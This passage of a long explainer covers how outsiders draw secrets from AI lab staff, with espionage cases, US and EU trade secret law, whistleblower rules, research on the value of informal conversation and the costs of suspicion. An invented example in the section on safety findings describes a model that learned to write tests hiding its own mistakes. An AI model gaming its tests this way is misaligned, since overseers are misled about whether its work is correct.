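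Ding's case is the best proven, and it involved taking documents rather than drawing out secrets in conversation. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department said he had taken over 2,000 confidential pages on Google's AI infrastructure to help China. According to an FBI official, his conviction was the first on economic espionage charges related to AI. Ding already had access to the documents, so he didn't need to get a colleague talking, and the documents held far more detail than anyone could have collected at a party.

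The OpenAI case is still open. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former engineer there, hid a recorder in toilet paper and left it behind the television in a room where executives meet. They have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which he denies. Investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer, and prosecutors say they are still investigating what he meant to do with them. They have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. His lawyer wrote in a court filing that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked as an agent for Saudi Arabia, his home country.

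In this case, a hidden recorder captures speech in an executive meeting without elicitation. The people there are talking to colleagues who are entitled to hear them, and nobody has steered the conversation, so they can't protect themselves by answering more carefully.

In a filing that Constantin quotes via the Financial Times, Anthropic writes of job applicants using false identities, "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted." Someone who gets hired this way can read internal documents and ask colleagues questions all day. Even an unsuccessful applicant may spend hours talking to engineers, and candidates are supposed to ask about the team's work. The filing doesn't make clear whether any of these applicants wanted secrets. Some people apply under false names for the salary or because they couldn't otherwise get a work permit.

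The phishing campaign is less like a party conversation. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, reports that the targets were experts who worked on AI policy at American think tanks and universities and in the legal sector. Probably few of them knew how a lab trains its models.

None of these cases shows a lab losing a training secret because someone drew it out in conversation at a conference, meetup or party, and there appears to be no other public case that does.

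### Reasons to be sceptical of the coverage

The three newspaper investigations overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. All three discuss the recorder at OpenAI, and the New York Times and the Financial Times also both discuss a second case. Readers who see the same stories in several papers may think there are many more incidents than there are.

The affair itself has drawn the most open scepticism. Isackson (2026), in *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble*, calls the "honeypot" explanation of Huang's November resignation unsubstantiated. He thinks it distracts readers from more important matters, including chip smuggling and the circular way AI companies finance one another. China's foreign ministry has also called the allegation unsubstantiated, though it would be expected to do so even if the allegation were true. Huang,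 who has since returned as chief executive, told congressional leaders in writing that he did not believe the woman was a spy.

Isackson's criticism is a useful warning against calling a relationship an intelligence operation before anyone has shown that it was one, but it has little bearing on the other cases. A jury convicted Ding after hearing the evidence against him, and his conviction doesn't depend on what happened at Nvidia. The criticism also isn't very relevant to conferences, because a romance with the head of a chip company is not a typical example of shop talk.

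Some of the people who describe the threat also earn money from it. The Financial Times quoted the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, as saying that big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email. Both companies gain customers when other companies worry about spies, so they have more reason to publicise alarming cases than a quiet year. They also see attacks that outsiders don't. Their general statements about how bad things have become probably deserve less weight than details others can check, such as a copied email or a false web address.

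Officials have interests of their own. In *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. They may well be right, but people with careers in counterintelligence are likely to think the field deserves more attention. The Korea Daily reports that after the arrest over the recorder, American law enforcement and intelligence agencies treated the incident as a severe threat to national security, though the charge so far is much narrower.

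The labs can also benefit from talk of foreign spies, which suggests to investors that they have something worth stealing and gives them a respectable reason to keep their methods secret. Anthropic's filing has a different motive, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if something goes wrong. Its warning that competitors could put pressure on its staff is therefore weak evidence that they have. Its statement that people have already applied under false identities is stronger evidence, since a company can get into legal trouble for telling investors something false about its past.

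The coverage might also understate elicitation. Reporters can write about an arrest, a recorder or a strange encounter at a gym, but would find it much harder to write about an engineer who told a pleasant stranger that a method had failed, especially if she never thought about it again. A lab that discovered such a leak would have little reason to announce it, because doing so could confirm the information.

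The less likely a case is to become public, the less the lack of one should reassure anyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer starts out thinking elicitation is equally likely to be common or rare at AI events. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a case would have become public by now if it were common, and a 2% chance if it were rare. Since no case has become public, the probability that it is common falls only slightly, from 50% to (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98), or about 45%.

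If she thought that common elicitation would have produced a public case 80% of the time, the same calculation would lower the probability that elicitation is common to about 17%. For conversations at parties, 20% seems more realistic than 80%. The target usually doesn't notice, and technical details can spread between companies without anyone establishing who leaked them, as happened with the GPT-4 rumours. Even if a lab identified both the engineer and the person who questioned her, there might be no recording of what they said. A prosecutor would also have to show that getting her to say it was a crime.

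## Is it illegal to draw out a secret in conversation, and what may staff lawfully say?

No American law forbids elicitation as such, but drawing a trade secret out of someone can be illegal. It depends mainly on whether the elicitor lied and whether he knew or should have known that the other person had a duty to keep quiet. Roman law already gave a remedy against anyone who induced another person's employee to divulge business secrets, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of court-made rules that American judges often follow.

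### What counts as a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company that sues must show that it had a trade secret and that somebody misappropriated it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The law firm Beck Reed Riden writes in its blog post *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that model weights and the training methods behind them "comfortably satisfy" this test.

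A failed experiment can also be a trade secret. The American Law Institute includes "negative" information, such as knowing that a process doesn't work, and requires only that it give its owner a more than trivial advantage. In the invented example, the engineer's complaint about four failed methods saved a rival $10 million, so the information would easily have met that standard. The rival would also have "used" the secret in the legal sense, which includes relying on it to speed up research. Proving this would be difficult, because a company that quietly cancels a test has no product to compare with the original.

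*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends that AI companies have staff sign clear confidentiality agreements, limit their access to the data and code they need, and recover devices and check company logs when someone leaves. This advice is mostly about employees who take files to a competitor. It does less to stop a current employee from talking about work she is entitled to know about.

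A lab's secrecy measures don't have to be perfect, so it doesn't lose legal protection just because one engineer is indiscreet. But if managers knew that staff regularly discussed training runs at parties and did nothing to stop it, a rival's lawyers would argue that the lab hadn't tried to keep them secret.

### Which ways of getting a secret are improper?

The U.S. Code (2021) defines "improper means" of acquiring a secret to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching or inducing a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. Misrepresentation and inducing a breach are the most relevant to conversation. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

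Hiding the purpose of a question isn't on the list. Someone who never says why he is asking hasn't obviously misrepresented anything. Courts can still find conduct improper when no other law forbids it, as an appeals court did in *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), a case about secretly photographing a plant from the air. A court would have to extend that reasoning a long way to cover a friendly chat that the engineer could have ended at any time.

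Lying to get a secret can also be a crime. The federal criminal provisions, reproduced on the website of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, cover anyone who knowingly obtains a trade secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception". If the person intends or knows that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents, the crime is economic espionage, punishable by up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Otherwise it may be theft of trade secrets, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the person intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner.

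Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, which is why a jury could convict Xu Yanjun even though the only document the GE engineer sent him was one GE had agreed to release.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has a looser test. It makes it unlawful to acquire a secret by unauthorised access to documents, files or objects, or by any other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". It doesn't mention misrepresentation, but lying about one's employer would be hard to defend as honest. This test might also make it easier for a court to condemn a carefully planned deception that involved no false statement. The directive covers civil claims and leaves criminal law to the member states. It could matter to people at this year's NeurIPS satellite meeting in Paris, since French law has to follow it.

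### Three conversations

The following cases are invented, and the outcomes are what the American rules suggest rather than what any court has decided.

An engineer from a rival lab, whose badge shows his real name and employer, asks a presenter whether the filter on her poster works on large models. She says it does, except on computer code. He hasn't lied, so his legal risk depends on whether he should have realised that she was breaching a confidence. According to the American Law Institute, someone who knowingly accepts a disclosure made in breach of confidence has acquired the secret improperly, and his familiarity with industry customs can help show that he had reason to know of the breach. The engineer presumably knows that labs don't allow this kind of answer, but a first-year student who asked the same question could reasonably assume that the presenter had permission to answer.

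The student may use the answer until he learns, or ought to realise, that she wasn't allowed to give it. After that, he is liable for any further use, though a court may treat him more leniently if he has already invested money or work in good faith.

The presenter is in more trouble than either visitor. She has probably broken her confidentiality agreement. As a current employee, she also owes her employer a duty of loyalty, which covers confidential information even if it isn't a trade secret. Her employer could discipline her, dismiss her or, in principle, sue her. She has almost certainly committed no crime, because she didn't mean to benefit anyone at her employer's expense.

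The secret probably keeps its legal protection, since telling one or two people doesn't necessarily end it if they keep the information to themselves. The lab can improve its chances by writing to the visitor before he builds anything on what he heard. It can only do this if the presenter tells somebody what she said.

A man who works for a rival lab phones an engineer and pretends to be a headhunter for a start-up. During the sham interview, she explains how her team scores a model's attempts at long tasks. His lie is plainly misrepresentation, so her employer could sue him and probably his company. He may also have committed theft of trade secrets, or economic espionage if he was working for a foreign state.

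His position would be stronger if he had given his real name and lied only about a failed experiment. That is also a misrepresentation, and the statutory list doesn't limit what the lie can be about. But the lab would have to persuade a court that the engineer wouldn't have given him the answer without the lie.

In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024), an appeals court considered a false identity used in an email rather than a conversation. David Rutstein wrote to Compulife, which keeps a secret database of life insurance rates. He claimed to have an account through one of its licensed customers and asked for help, and Compulife gave him access without checking. The defendants later argued that Compulife hadn't taken reasonable care of its secret. The court disagreed, because it was reasonable to believe that someone asking for specialised help on a customer's behalf worked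 for that customer. Compulife had also encrypted the database and controlled its use through licences.

The court upheld an award of about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The defendants lost the trade secret claim because they had used a program to extract millions of insurance quotes from Compulife's website. The decision is therefore good support for the idea that a company can keep its legal rights after falling for a lie, but it doesn't establish that the lie alone would have been enough to win.

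The engineer who talked to the false headhunter has a better excuse than the poster presenter, but only a partial one, because her confidentiality agreement would normally forbid her to tell a real headhunter either. The secret should keep its legal protection if her employer finds out in time to get a court order against the man and his company.

An engineer on a conference panel tells 300 people that her lab goes through its best text five times during training. Most of the audience face very little legal risk, because they came to a public event and listened. Thomson Reuters (2024) lists industry trade shows among the legitimate sources from which a company may derive a competitor's secret.

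As an exception, a listener who realises that the speaker has revealed a secret by mistake can be liable for using it, provided the speaker's employer had taken reasonable precautions. This protection is unlikely to last long, because a fact stops being a trade secret once competitors can readily learn it, and using it after that is not misappropriation. If somebody posts a recording that evening, the lab has probably lost the secret for good.

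That leaves the engineer as the only obvious person for the lab to blame. She broke the same duties as the poster presenter and did more damage. If she revealed the secret to hurt her employer, she could be liable for misappropriation even if she gained nothing.

The result would be less clear if she had spoken at a private dinner. A guest owes a duty of confidence if he agreed to keep the secret before he heard it, or if the circumstances made it reasonable to think he had. If she reveals the secret before asking the guests to keep it, they have had no chance to refuse, so her request doesn't bind them.

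### General skill and the employer's secret

An engineer may take much of what she learns at work with her when she leaves. The American Law Institute excludes an employee's general skill, knowledge, training and experience from trade secret protection, even if the employer paid for her to acquire them. According to the Boston Bar Association's *Distinguishing Employees' General Skill or Knowledge from Protectable Trade Secrets*, Massachusetts courts have recognised this limit since at least 1912, partly so that people can change jobs and practise their profession. The European Union likewise excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work.

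Knowing how to find the fault when a training run goes wrong is a skill that engineers at many companies have. The exact mixture of text used to train an unreleased model is the employer's secret. A sense that some method isn't worth trying is harder to classify as skill or secret, because an engineer may have got it from watching her employer spend millions of dollars on failed tests, and she can hardly forget it when she joins another lab.

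In such cases, the employer has to prove that the information is a secret. Information that only one company has is more likely to be a secret than information common in the industry, and it helps the employer's case if competitors have tried to work it out and failed. Judges are more suspicious of an employee who leaves with documents than of one who relies on memory, although remembering a secret doesn't make it the employee's property. Courts ordinarily won't protect information if doing so would prevent the employee from getting a job that suits her qualifications.

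These rules matter most after she has left. While she still works at the lab, her duty of loyalty also covers confidential information that isn't a trade secret. It doesn't ordinarily stop her from repeating common knowledge or things she has no reason to think are confidential. At the invented after-party, the engineer could safely have told the man that repeated text needs careful cleaning, if most people in the field know that. She got into difficulty by adding that her lab repeats its best text more than four times. Leaving out "we" wouldn't always have helped, because advice she could have learned only from her employer's unpublished experiments still reveals the result.

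### What an employer may not forbid

A confidentiality agreement can't lawfully cover everything an employee knows. Under the National Labor Relations Act, most private-sector employees in the United States may discuss their pay and working conditions with one another. The Act excludes supervisors, and because it protects employees who act together, it may not cover one employee's complaint to a stranger. California law goes further. Employers there can't forbid staff to disclose their own wages or working conditions, though they can forbid them to disclose trade secrets. A California lab may warn an engineer that elicitors look for unhappy employees, but it can't order her to keep quiet about her salary or long hours.

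The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects some disclosures of trade secrets. An employee can't be held liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers documents she files in court under seal. It extends to contractors and consultants, and employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who didn't receive the notice.

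The immunity doesn't cover telling a journalist, a friend or a helpful stranger who claims to know someone in government. European Union law, by contrast, requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim against a person who revealed misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and it doesn't limit this protection to disclosures made to officials or lawyers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection for staff at companies that train the largest AI models. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, such a company may not use a policy or contract to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If one of these employees shows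 that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law's protection for reporting dangers covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that nobody yet knows how many people this includes. The danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although labs often use them to test models for safety. Under California's older whistleblower statute, any employee may report a suspected violation of law, including violations of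 SB 53, to the authorities. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a large lab, though an employee can also sue for damages.

Neither the federal immunity nor SB 53's list of recipients mentions independent evaluators such as METR. An employee who wants to discuss a danger with an outside expert therefore usually needs her employer's permission, even if the expert would understand the problem better than any official she is free to tell. Contact with METR is part of the dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026.

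## What is lost when researchers stop talking?

An engineer can talk to people from rival labs about published papers, common knowledge and the skills of her trade without breaking her confidentiality agreement. If she becomes too wary even for these conversations, she gives nothing away but also stops hearing what other people have learned. Several economists have tried to measure the value of such contact, and other researchers have studied scientists who became afraid of it.

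### Why rivals help each other

Engineers at competing firms often give each other technical help and expect help in return. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, named this practice know-how trading in a 1987 article. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *Cooperation Between Rivals* that it often begins at conferences, where engineers meet and privately note who seems to know what. Later, an engineer who is stuck on a problem phones an acquaintance at another company. If the answer isn't vital to the acquaintance's own firm and the caller seems competent enough to be useful one day, the acquaintance helps, and may even run a special computer simulation for him. Nobody keeps a record of these favours, but the caller feels that he owes one.

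Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest American minimill firms, which make steel from scrap, and at six others chosen at random. All ten firms traded know-how, sometimes with direct rivals, and some had trained a competitor's workers for free. He added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because other managers told him it behaved differently. Quanex allowed no plant visits and thought it had nothing to learn from the others. Von Hippel couldn't check what the managers told him about trading, but their detailed accounts were very similar.

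To explain why a firm would help a rival, he imagined two firms that each know one useful thing the other doesn't. A piece of know-how earns a firm R if its rival also has it, and an extra ΔR if the rival doesn't. The table shows what one firm earns in each case.

| | The other firm shares | The other firm keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | 2R | R |
| This firm keeps quiet | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

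In a single exchange, a firm always earns ΔR more by keeping quiet, whatever the other firm does. But if R is larger than ΔR, two firms that both keep quiet earn less (R + ΔR each) than two that share (2R each). Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that expect to deal with each other again can escape it, because others will stop helping a firm that takes help and gives none.

In an invented example where R is $3 million and ΔR is $1 million, two firms earn $6 million each if they share and $4 million each if they keep quiet. If ΔR is $5 million instead, they still earn $6 million each by sharing but earn $8 million each by keeping quiet, so trading no longer makes sense.

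The value of a secret can also change with time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again after it was awarded. So close to the deadline, a competitor had no time to develop the know-how itself.

Individual engineers can misjudge what a secret is worth. One minimill had found a way to roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it for several years. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which made its sales department furious. As far as von Hippel's account goes, the production staff were following the friendly habits of their industry, and nobody had tricked them.

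AI labs could gain from trading too. Suppose two labs have each wasted months on methods that the other is about to try, and hearing about these failures would save each lab $10 million, as in the earlier example of the eight methods. The trade would also let each lab catch up by about six weeks on a problem where the other is ahead. If that lead is worth less than $10 million, both labs should trade. In a close race to release the next model, it may be worth far more, and the labs would then be like the aerospace firms before a contract.

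Von Hippel's argument supports a lab that decides to let its staff trade some kinds of know-how, but it is a poor excuse for an engineer who does so on her own. Senior managers at the minimills knew about the trading and approved of it, but engineers in some other industries seemed to trade somewhat secretly. Von Hippel also points out that an engineer may help people at rival firms partly to improve her chances of getting a job there, so her interests and her employer's can differ.

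An elicitor wants the best result in the table, 2R + ΔR, which goes to the firm that listens and gives nothing back. The engineers von Hippel studied had some protection against this because they usually knew the caller, could judge from his questions whether he had anything to offer, and could refuse him next time. A stranger at a party who is flying home the next day has less to fear from a bad reputation, and the secret he offers in exchange may be invented.

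### What happens when people can't meet

Companies with friendly engineers may succeed for other reasons, so it is hard to show that the engineers' conversations have any effect. Economists have therefore looked for cases where something outside people's control stopped them from meeting.

*Bar Talk* (Andrews, 2021) studied how the closing of American saloons affected patenting. Early in the twentieth century, many workers spent much of their free time in saloons, some of which catered to particular trades. Counties could decide whether to allow saloons until their state banned alcohol everywhere. A ban closed the saloons in "wet" counties but changed little in counties that were already dry. Andrews compared patents in the two kinds of county before and after each state's ban, using only counties whose attitude to alcohol seemed stable.

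Before a ban, patenting followed parallel paths in the wet and dry counties. Afterward it fell by 8–18% in the wet counties relative to the dry ones, depending on the method and sample, and returned to its earlier path after four to six years. In a summary of a later version, Andrews (2023) puts the drop at 13–35%. The drop itself seems better established than its size.

Other checks suggest that conversation mattered. Patenting fell more in wet counties with more bartenders per person, and less where people had other places to meet, such as barbershops. It hardly fell among women, who rarely went to saloons. When voters rejected a state ban, patenting didn't fall. Changes in how much people drank didn't explain the result, so patenting seems to have fallen because people spent less time together.

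In the 2021 version, Andrews reported that inventors with earlier patents found new collaborators after the saloons closed. In the 2023 version, he reported that they struggled to find new collaborators and kept working with their old ones. In both versions, inventors moved into different kinds of technology, so the closures may have changed what people invented for longer than they changed how much they invented.

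A cancelled conference offers evidence closer to NeurIPS. In August 2012 the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published the programme, so de Leon and McQuillin (2020) knew which papers would have been presented. For *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, they collected 29,142 papers from the association's annual meetings and a similar series in the Midwest, from 2009 to 2012. They then tested whether the association's 2012 papers did worse than those from its earlier meetings, after allowing for any change at the Midwest meeting in the same year.

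A paper on the cancelled programme was about three percentage points less likely to be cited within two years, and about five points less likely within four. De Leon and McQuillin calculate that a conference raises a paper's chance of being cited by about 40%. Less established authors seemed to gain because the conference helped them improve their work. Well-known authors gained more from advertising, since people in the same session went on to cite them. Estimates based on the hurricane probably understate the full value of a conference, because the authors had already prepared their talks and the association posted them printed programmes.

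Campos, Leon and McQuillin used the same storm in *Lost in the Storm* to study collaboration. Among 17,467 academics, the cancellation made people 16% less likely to later co-write with someone else on the programme. The missing partnerships were between people at different institutions, who have fewer other chances to meet. But de Leon and McQuillin, describing the same work, add that the academics didn't produce fewer papers, after adjusting for quality. They apparently worked with people they already knew, or alone.

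Even a short meeting can make researchers more likely to work together. Campos and colleagues describe an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which organisers assigned researchers at random to small brainstorming groups at an event about a grant. The researchers were 75% more likely to apply for a grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another.

Andrews also mentions the bars where Silicon Valley's early chip engineers went after work to, in the writer Tom Wolfe's words, "have a drink and gossip and brag and trade war stories". Gossiping and showing off are on the FBI's list of tendencies that elicitors exploit. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, argued in *Regional Advantage* (1994) that such talk was one of the region's strengths. Silicon Valley engineers changed jobs often and stayed in touch with former colleagues, so a solution found at one company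 soon reached others. The computer companies along Route 128, near Boston, did more of their work in-house and were more secretive. Silicon Valley recovered from its troubles in the 1980s, while Route 128 fell behind.

Saxenian compared only two regions, and they differed in other ways. Many Boston companies depended on minicomputers, which were losing customers to smaller machines. California courts also generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so engineers there could take their skills to a rival more easily. These moves would have spread know-how even if engineers from different companies had never socialized.

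None of these studies separates harmless talk from talk that gives away an employer's secret. The political scientists were presenting papers that they wanted everyone to read, and the saloons' customers lost conversations about every subject. A lab that tells its staff not to discuss training runs removes only one subject. The advice that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received this year to avoid strangers at industry events is more like closing the saloons, because it would end conversations on every subject with people an engineer can't meet at her own office.

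### What suspicion has cost

Scientists can also stop talking out of fear. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also examined universities. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, began its own inquiries into scientists who hadn't disclosed foreign funding.

In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and used the addresses on published papers to track moves between countries. According to Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, 61% of those surveyed had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants. Departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China.

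Xie's team acknowledged in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, that the survey's 1,304 responses came from a convenience sample. Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer, which would make the percentages too high. Scientists who considered moving also didn't necessarily move. The counts of departures don't depend on who answered the survey, but they can't show why each person left. China was offering good jobs in the same years, and the pandemic disrupted many careers.

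*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared the publications of 35,140 American life scientists who had co-written papers with colleagues in China to those of 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group published 2.1% fewer papers in the main medical database than the comparison would predict, and citations to their papers fell by 10.1%. The loss was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on work with China.

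The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, though the pandemic might explain part of it, since China's restrictions could have hurt its foreign partners more than other countries' restrictions did. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Several said that they were less willing to start projects with people in China, and that changing topics had somewhat hurt their work.

By July 2021, the NIH's disclosed cases involved 214 scientists. Even if all 214 belonged to the group with ties to China, they would be only 0.6% of it. The inquiries therefore seem to have affected many people nobody had accused of anything.

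Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of fields in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. Agencies may have turned these scientists down more often, or the scientists may have stopped applying, as many in Xie's survey said they had.

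By the end of 2021, 8% of the scientists with ties to China had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. The losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. Many scientists moved to new topics, and they generally lost less funding. But moving gave little protection to scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers, and in sensitive fields, those who moved had even larger losses.

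Some officials have accepted that the policies did harm. Monica Bertagnolli, as director of the NIH, said government actions had "unintended consequences" and created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the campaign had found little or no evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. His article is an editorial and does not count cases, and any espionage the campaign deterred would be hard to see.

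These findings are much weaker evidence about the effects of a one-hour course on elicitation. The scientists faced possible criminal charges or losing a grant or a job, and many felt that their ancestry made them suspects. A course that explains flattery and bracketing carries none of these threats. None of the studies includes a group that received only training, so it would be wrong to tell a lab that a course will reduce its citations by 10%.

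But the studies do make one kind of harm more plausible. Scientists changed what they worked on and with whom because of what had happened to a few others. A course could have a similar but milder effect if it included stories of dismissals and left staff unsure what they were allowed to say. It could do more damage if it taught them to be wary of colleagues with Chinese names. Those colleagues would be harmed most, and the training wouldn't help anyone notice someone from a local competitor.

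### Where governments have drawn the line

American officials had a similar argument during the Cold War, when some of them wanted to keep Soviet scientists away from university research. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but concluded that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss. It argued that the country would be safer staying ahead through its own achievements than trying to keep its science secret.

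Corson's panel allowed for a narrow grey area. It recommended restricting university research only if a technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing quickly, with a short time from basic science to use.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon.
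- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that has it protects it equally well.

Much of AI would pass the first two tests today if China replaced the Soviet Union in them. The fourth is harder to pass, because Chinese developers publish strong models and describe many of their methods. A general rule against discussing language models would fail it, though a training method that one American lab discovered last month and told nobody about might pass.

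In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under it, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research, which companies keep to themselves for commercial reasons.

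This gives a university researcher a fairly clear answer, since unclassified work that she intends to publish is generally open. It gives an engineer at a frontier lab almost no protection, because her unpublished results are proprietary. When the labs stopped describing how they trained their models, similar work no longer met Reagan's definition of fundamental research. The transformer paper would have met it in 2017, but a comparable discovery that a company keeps secret today would not.

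Recent guidance leaves more of these judgments to researchers. In August 2025 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), then the US government's lead office for countering foreign spies, published *Safeguarding Academia*. NCSC calls international collaboration "a cornerstone of academic excellence" and says its concern is China's government and intelligence services, not Chinese people or Chinese Americans. It advises researchers attending conferences abroad to be clear about what they should and shouldn't discuss, and to notice who wants further contact.

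Following that advice would do science very little harm. Other parts of the bulletin are harder to follow without avoiding ordinary colleagues. NCSC's signs of elicitation include unsolicited invitations to speak at a foreign conference, requests to review papers and an acquaintance's unusual interest in one's work. A successful scientist receives all of these. NCSC also tells researchers to consider whether their work has both military and civilian uses, but almost any general advance in AI does, so the question doesn't help them decide what they may discuss and what they should protect.

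The bulletin also departs from the spirit of NSDD-189, which it never mentions. As an example of harm, NCSC cites a Chinese advance in nuclear power that it attributes largely to the use of publicly available American research. Corson's panel knew that rivals would read published science but thought the United States gained more by publishing it. A researcher who counts every foreign use of her published work as a loss will find it hard to tell when she is allowed to talk.

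### When a safety finding is also a secret

Some knowledge is more useful to a company if its competitors have it too. Von Hippel mentions chemical companies that told each other about the dangers of dioxin, a toxic by-product. In his terms, ΔR can be close to zero or negative for such knowledge, because an accident at one company may bring lawsuits and stricter rules for the whole industry. His table leaves out the public, who may gain the most when rivals share a warning.

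In AI, a warning can be hard to separate from an algorithmic secret. In an invented example, an engineer's team rewarded a model for passing software tests that the model had written itself. The model learned to write tests that hid its mistakes, and the team dropped the method. At a dinner, someone from another lab tells the engineer that his team is about to try the same method on a much larger model. If she warns him, she may prevent a dangerous system from reaching the public, but she also saves a competitor from repeating a failed experiment.

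She can't tell whether he is an elicitor who made up his team's plans. Saying nothing protects her employer if he is, but if he is an honest colleague, it leaves him to make the same mistake. The best solution is for her employer to publish the finding or give her permission to discuss it, so she doesn't have to weigh public safety against her contract at dinner. Without permission, she may say only what her employer would approve of, as Shlegeris's contacts in AI safety usually do.

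The law lets her report some dangers to officials, but she might also want to tell an outside evaluator. The limits of such contact became part of a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

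The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with the evaluator METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

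The dispute was about the handling of sensitive information and contact with an outside evaluator, not elicitation. It therefore doesn't show that strangers are drawing secrets out of OpenAI's staff, or that training about elicitation silences anyone. The public accounts don't settle whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule, because that depends on what they shared and what permission they had.

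The firings could make other staff more cautious even if OpenAI was right. An employee who knows only the public accounts can't tell exactly what the three did wrong, or whether her own messages to METR would get her fired too. Writing less to METR would be the safest choice for her career, and METR might then be slower to learn about a problem with a model that millions of people use.

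## Can people be trained to resist elicitation?

Training would be a good alternative to silence if it taught staff to protect a few secrets and talk freely about everything else. Only one experiment seems to have directly tested whether advice helps people resist the Scharff technique, and the advice made no measurable difference. Trials of training against phishing, phone scams and strangers at the office door have had more mixed results.

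### Advice that didn't help

In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) asked 120 people to play sources. They told half of them that they could protect information by considering what the interviewer already knew, then telling him things he seemed to know. A source who does this well looks cooperative but reveals nothing new. The researchers then interviewed each person using either the Scharff technique or the direct approach.

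Informed sources gave an average of 1.62 facts that the interviewer already had, and uninformed sources gave 1.65. The informed sources would have given more if the advice had worked. The interview method mattered much more. Sources gave 2.18 old facts in response to direct questions and 1.08 with the Scharff technique. Rantamäki and colleagues concluded that both methods might remain about equally effective for getting new information from a source who knows the strategy.

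When they faced the Scharff technique, the informed sources tried to use more strategies than the uninformed sources did, but without success.

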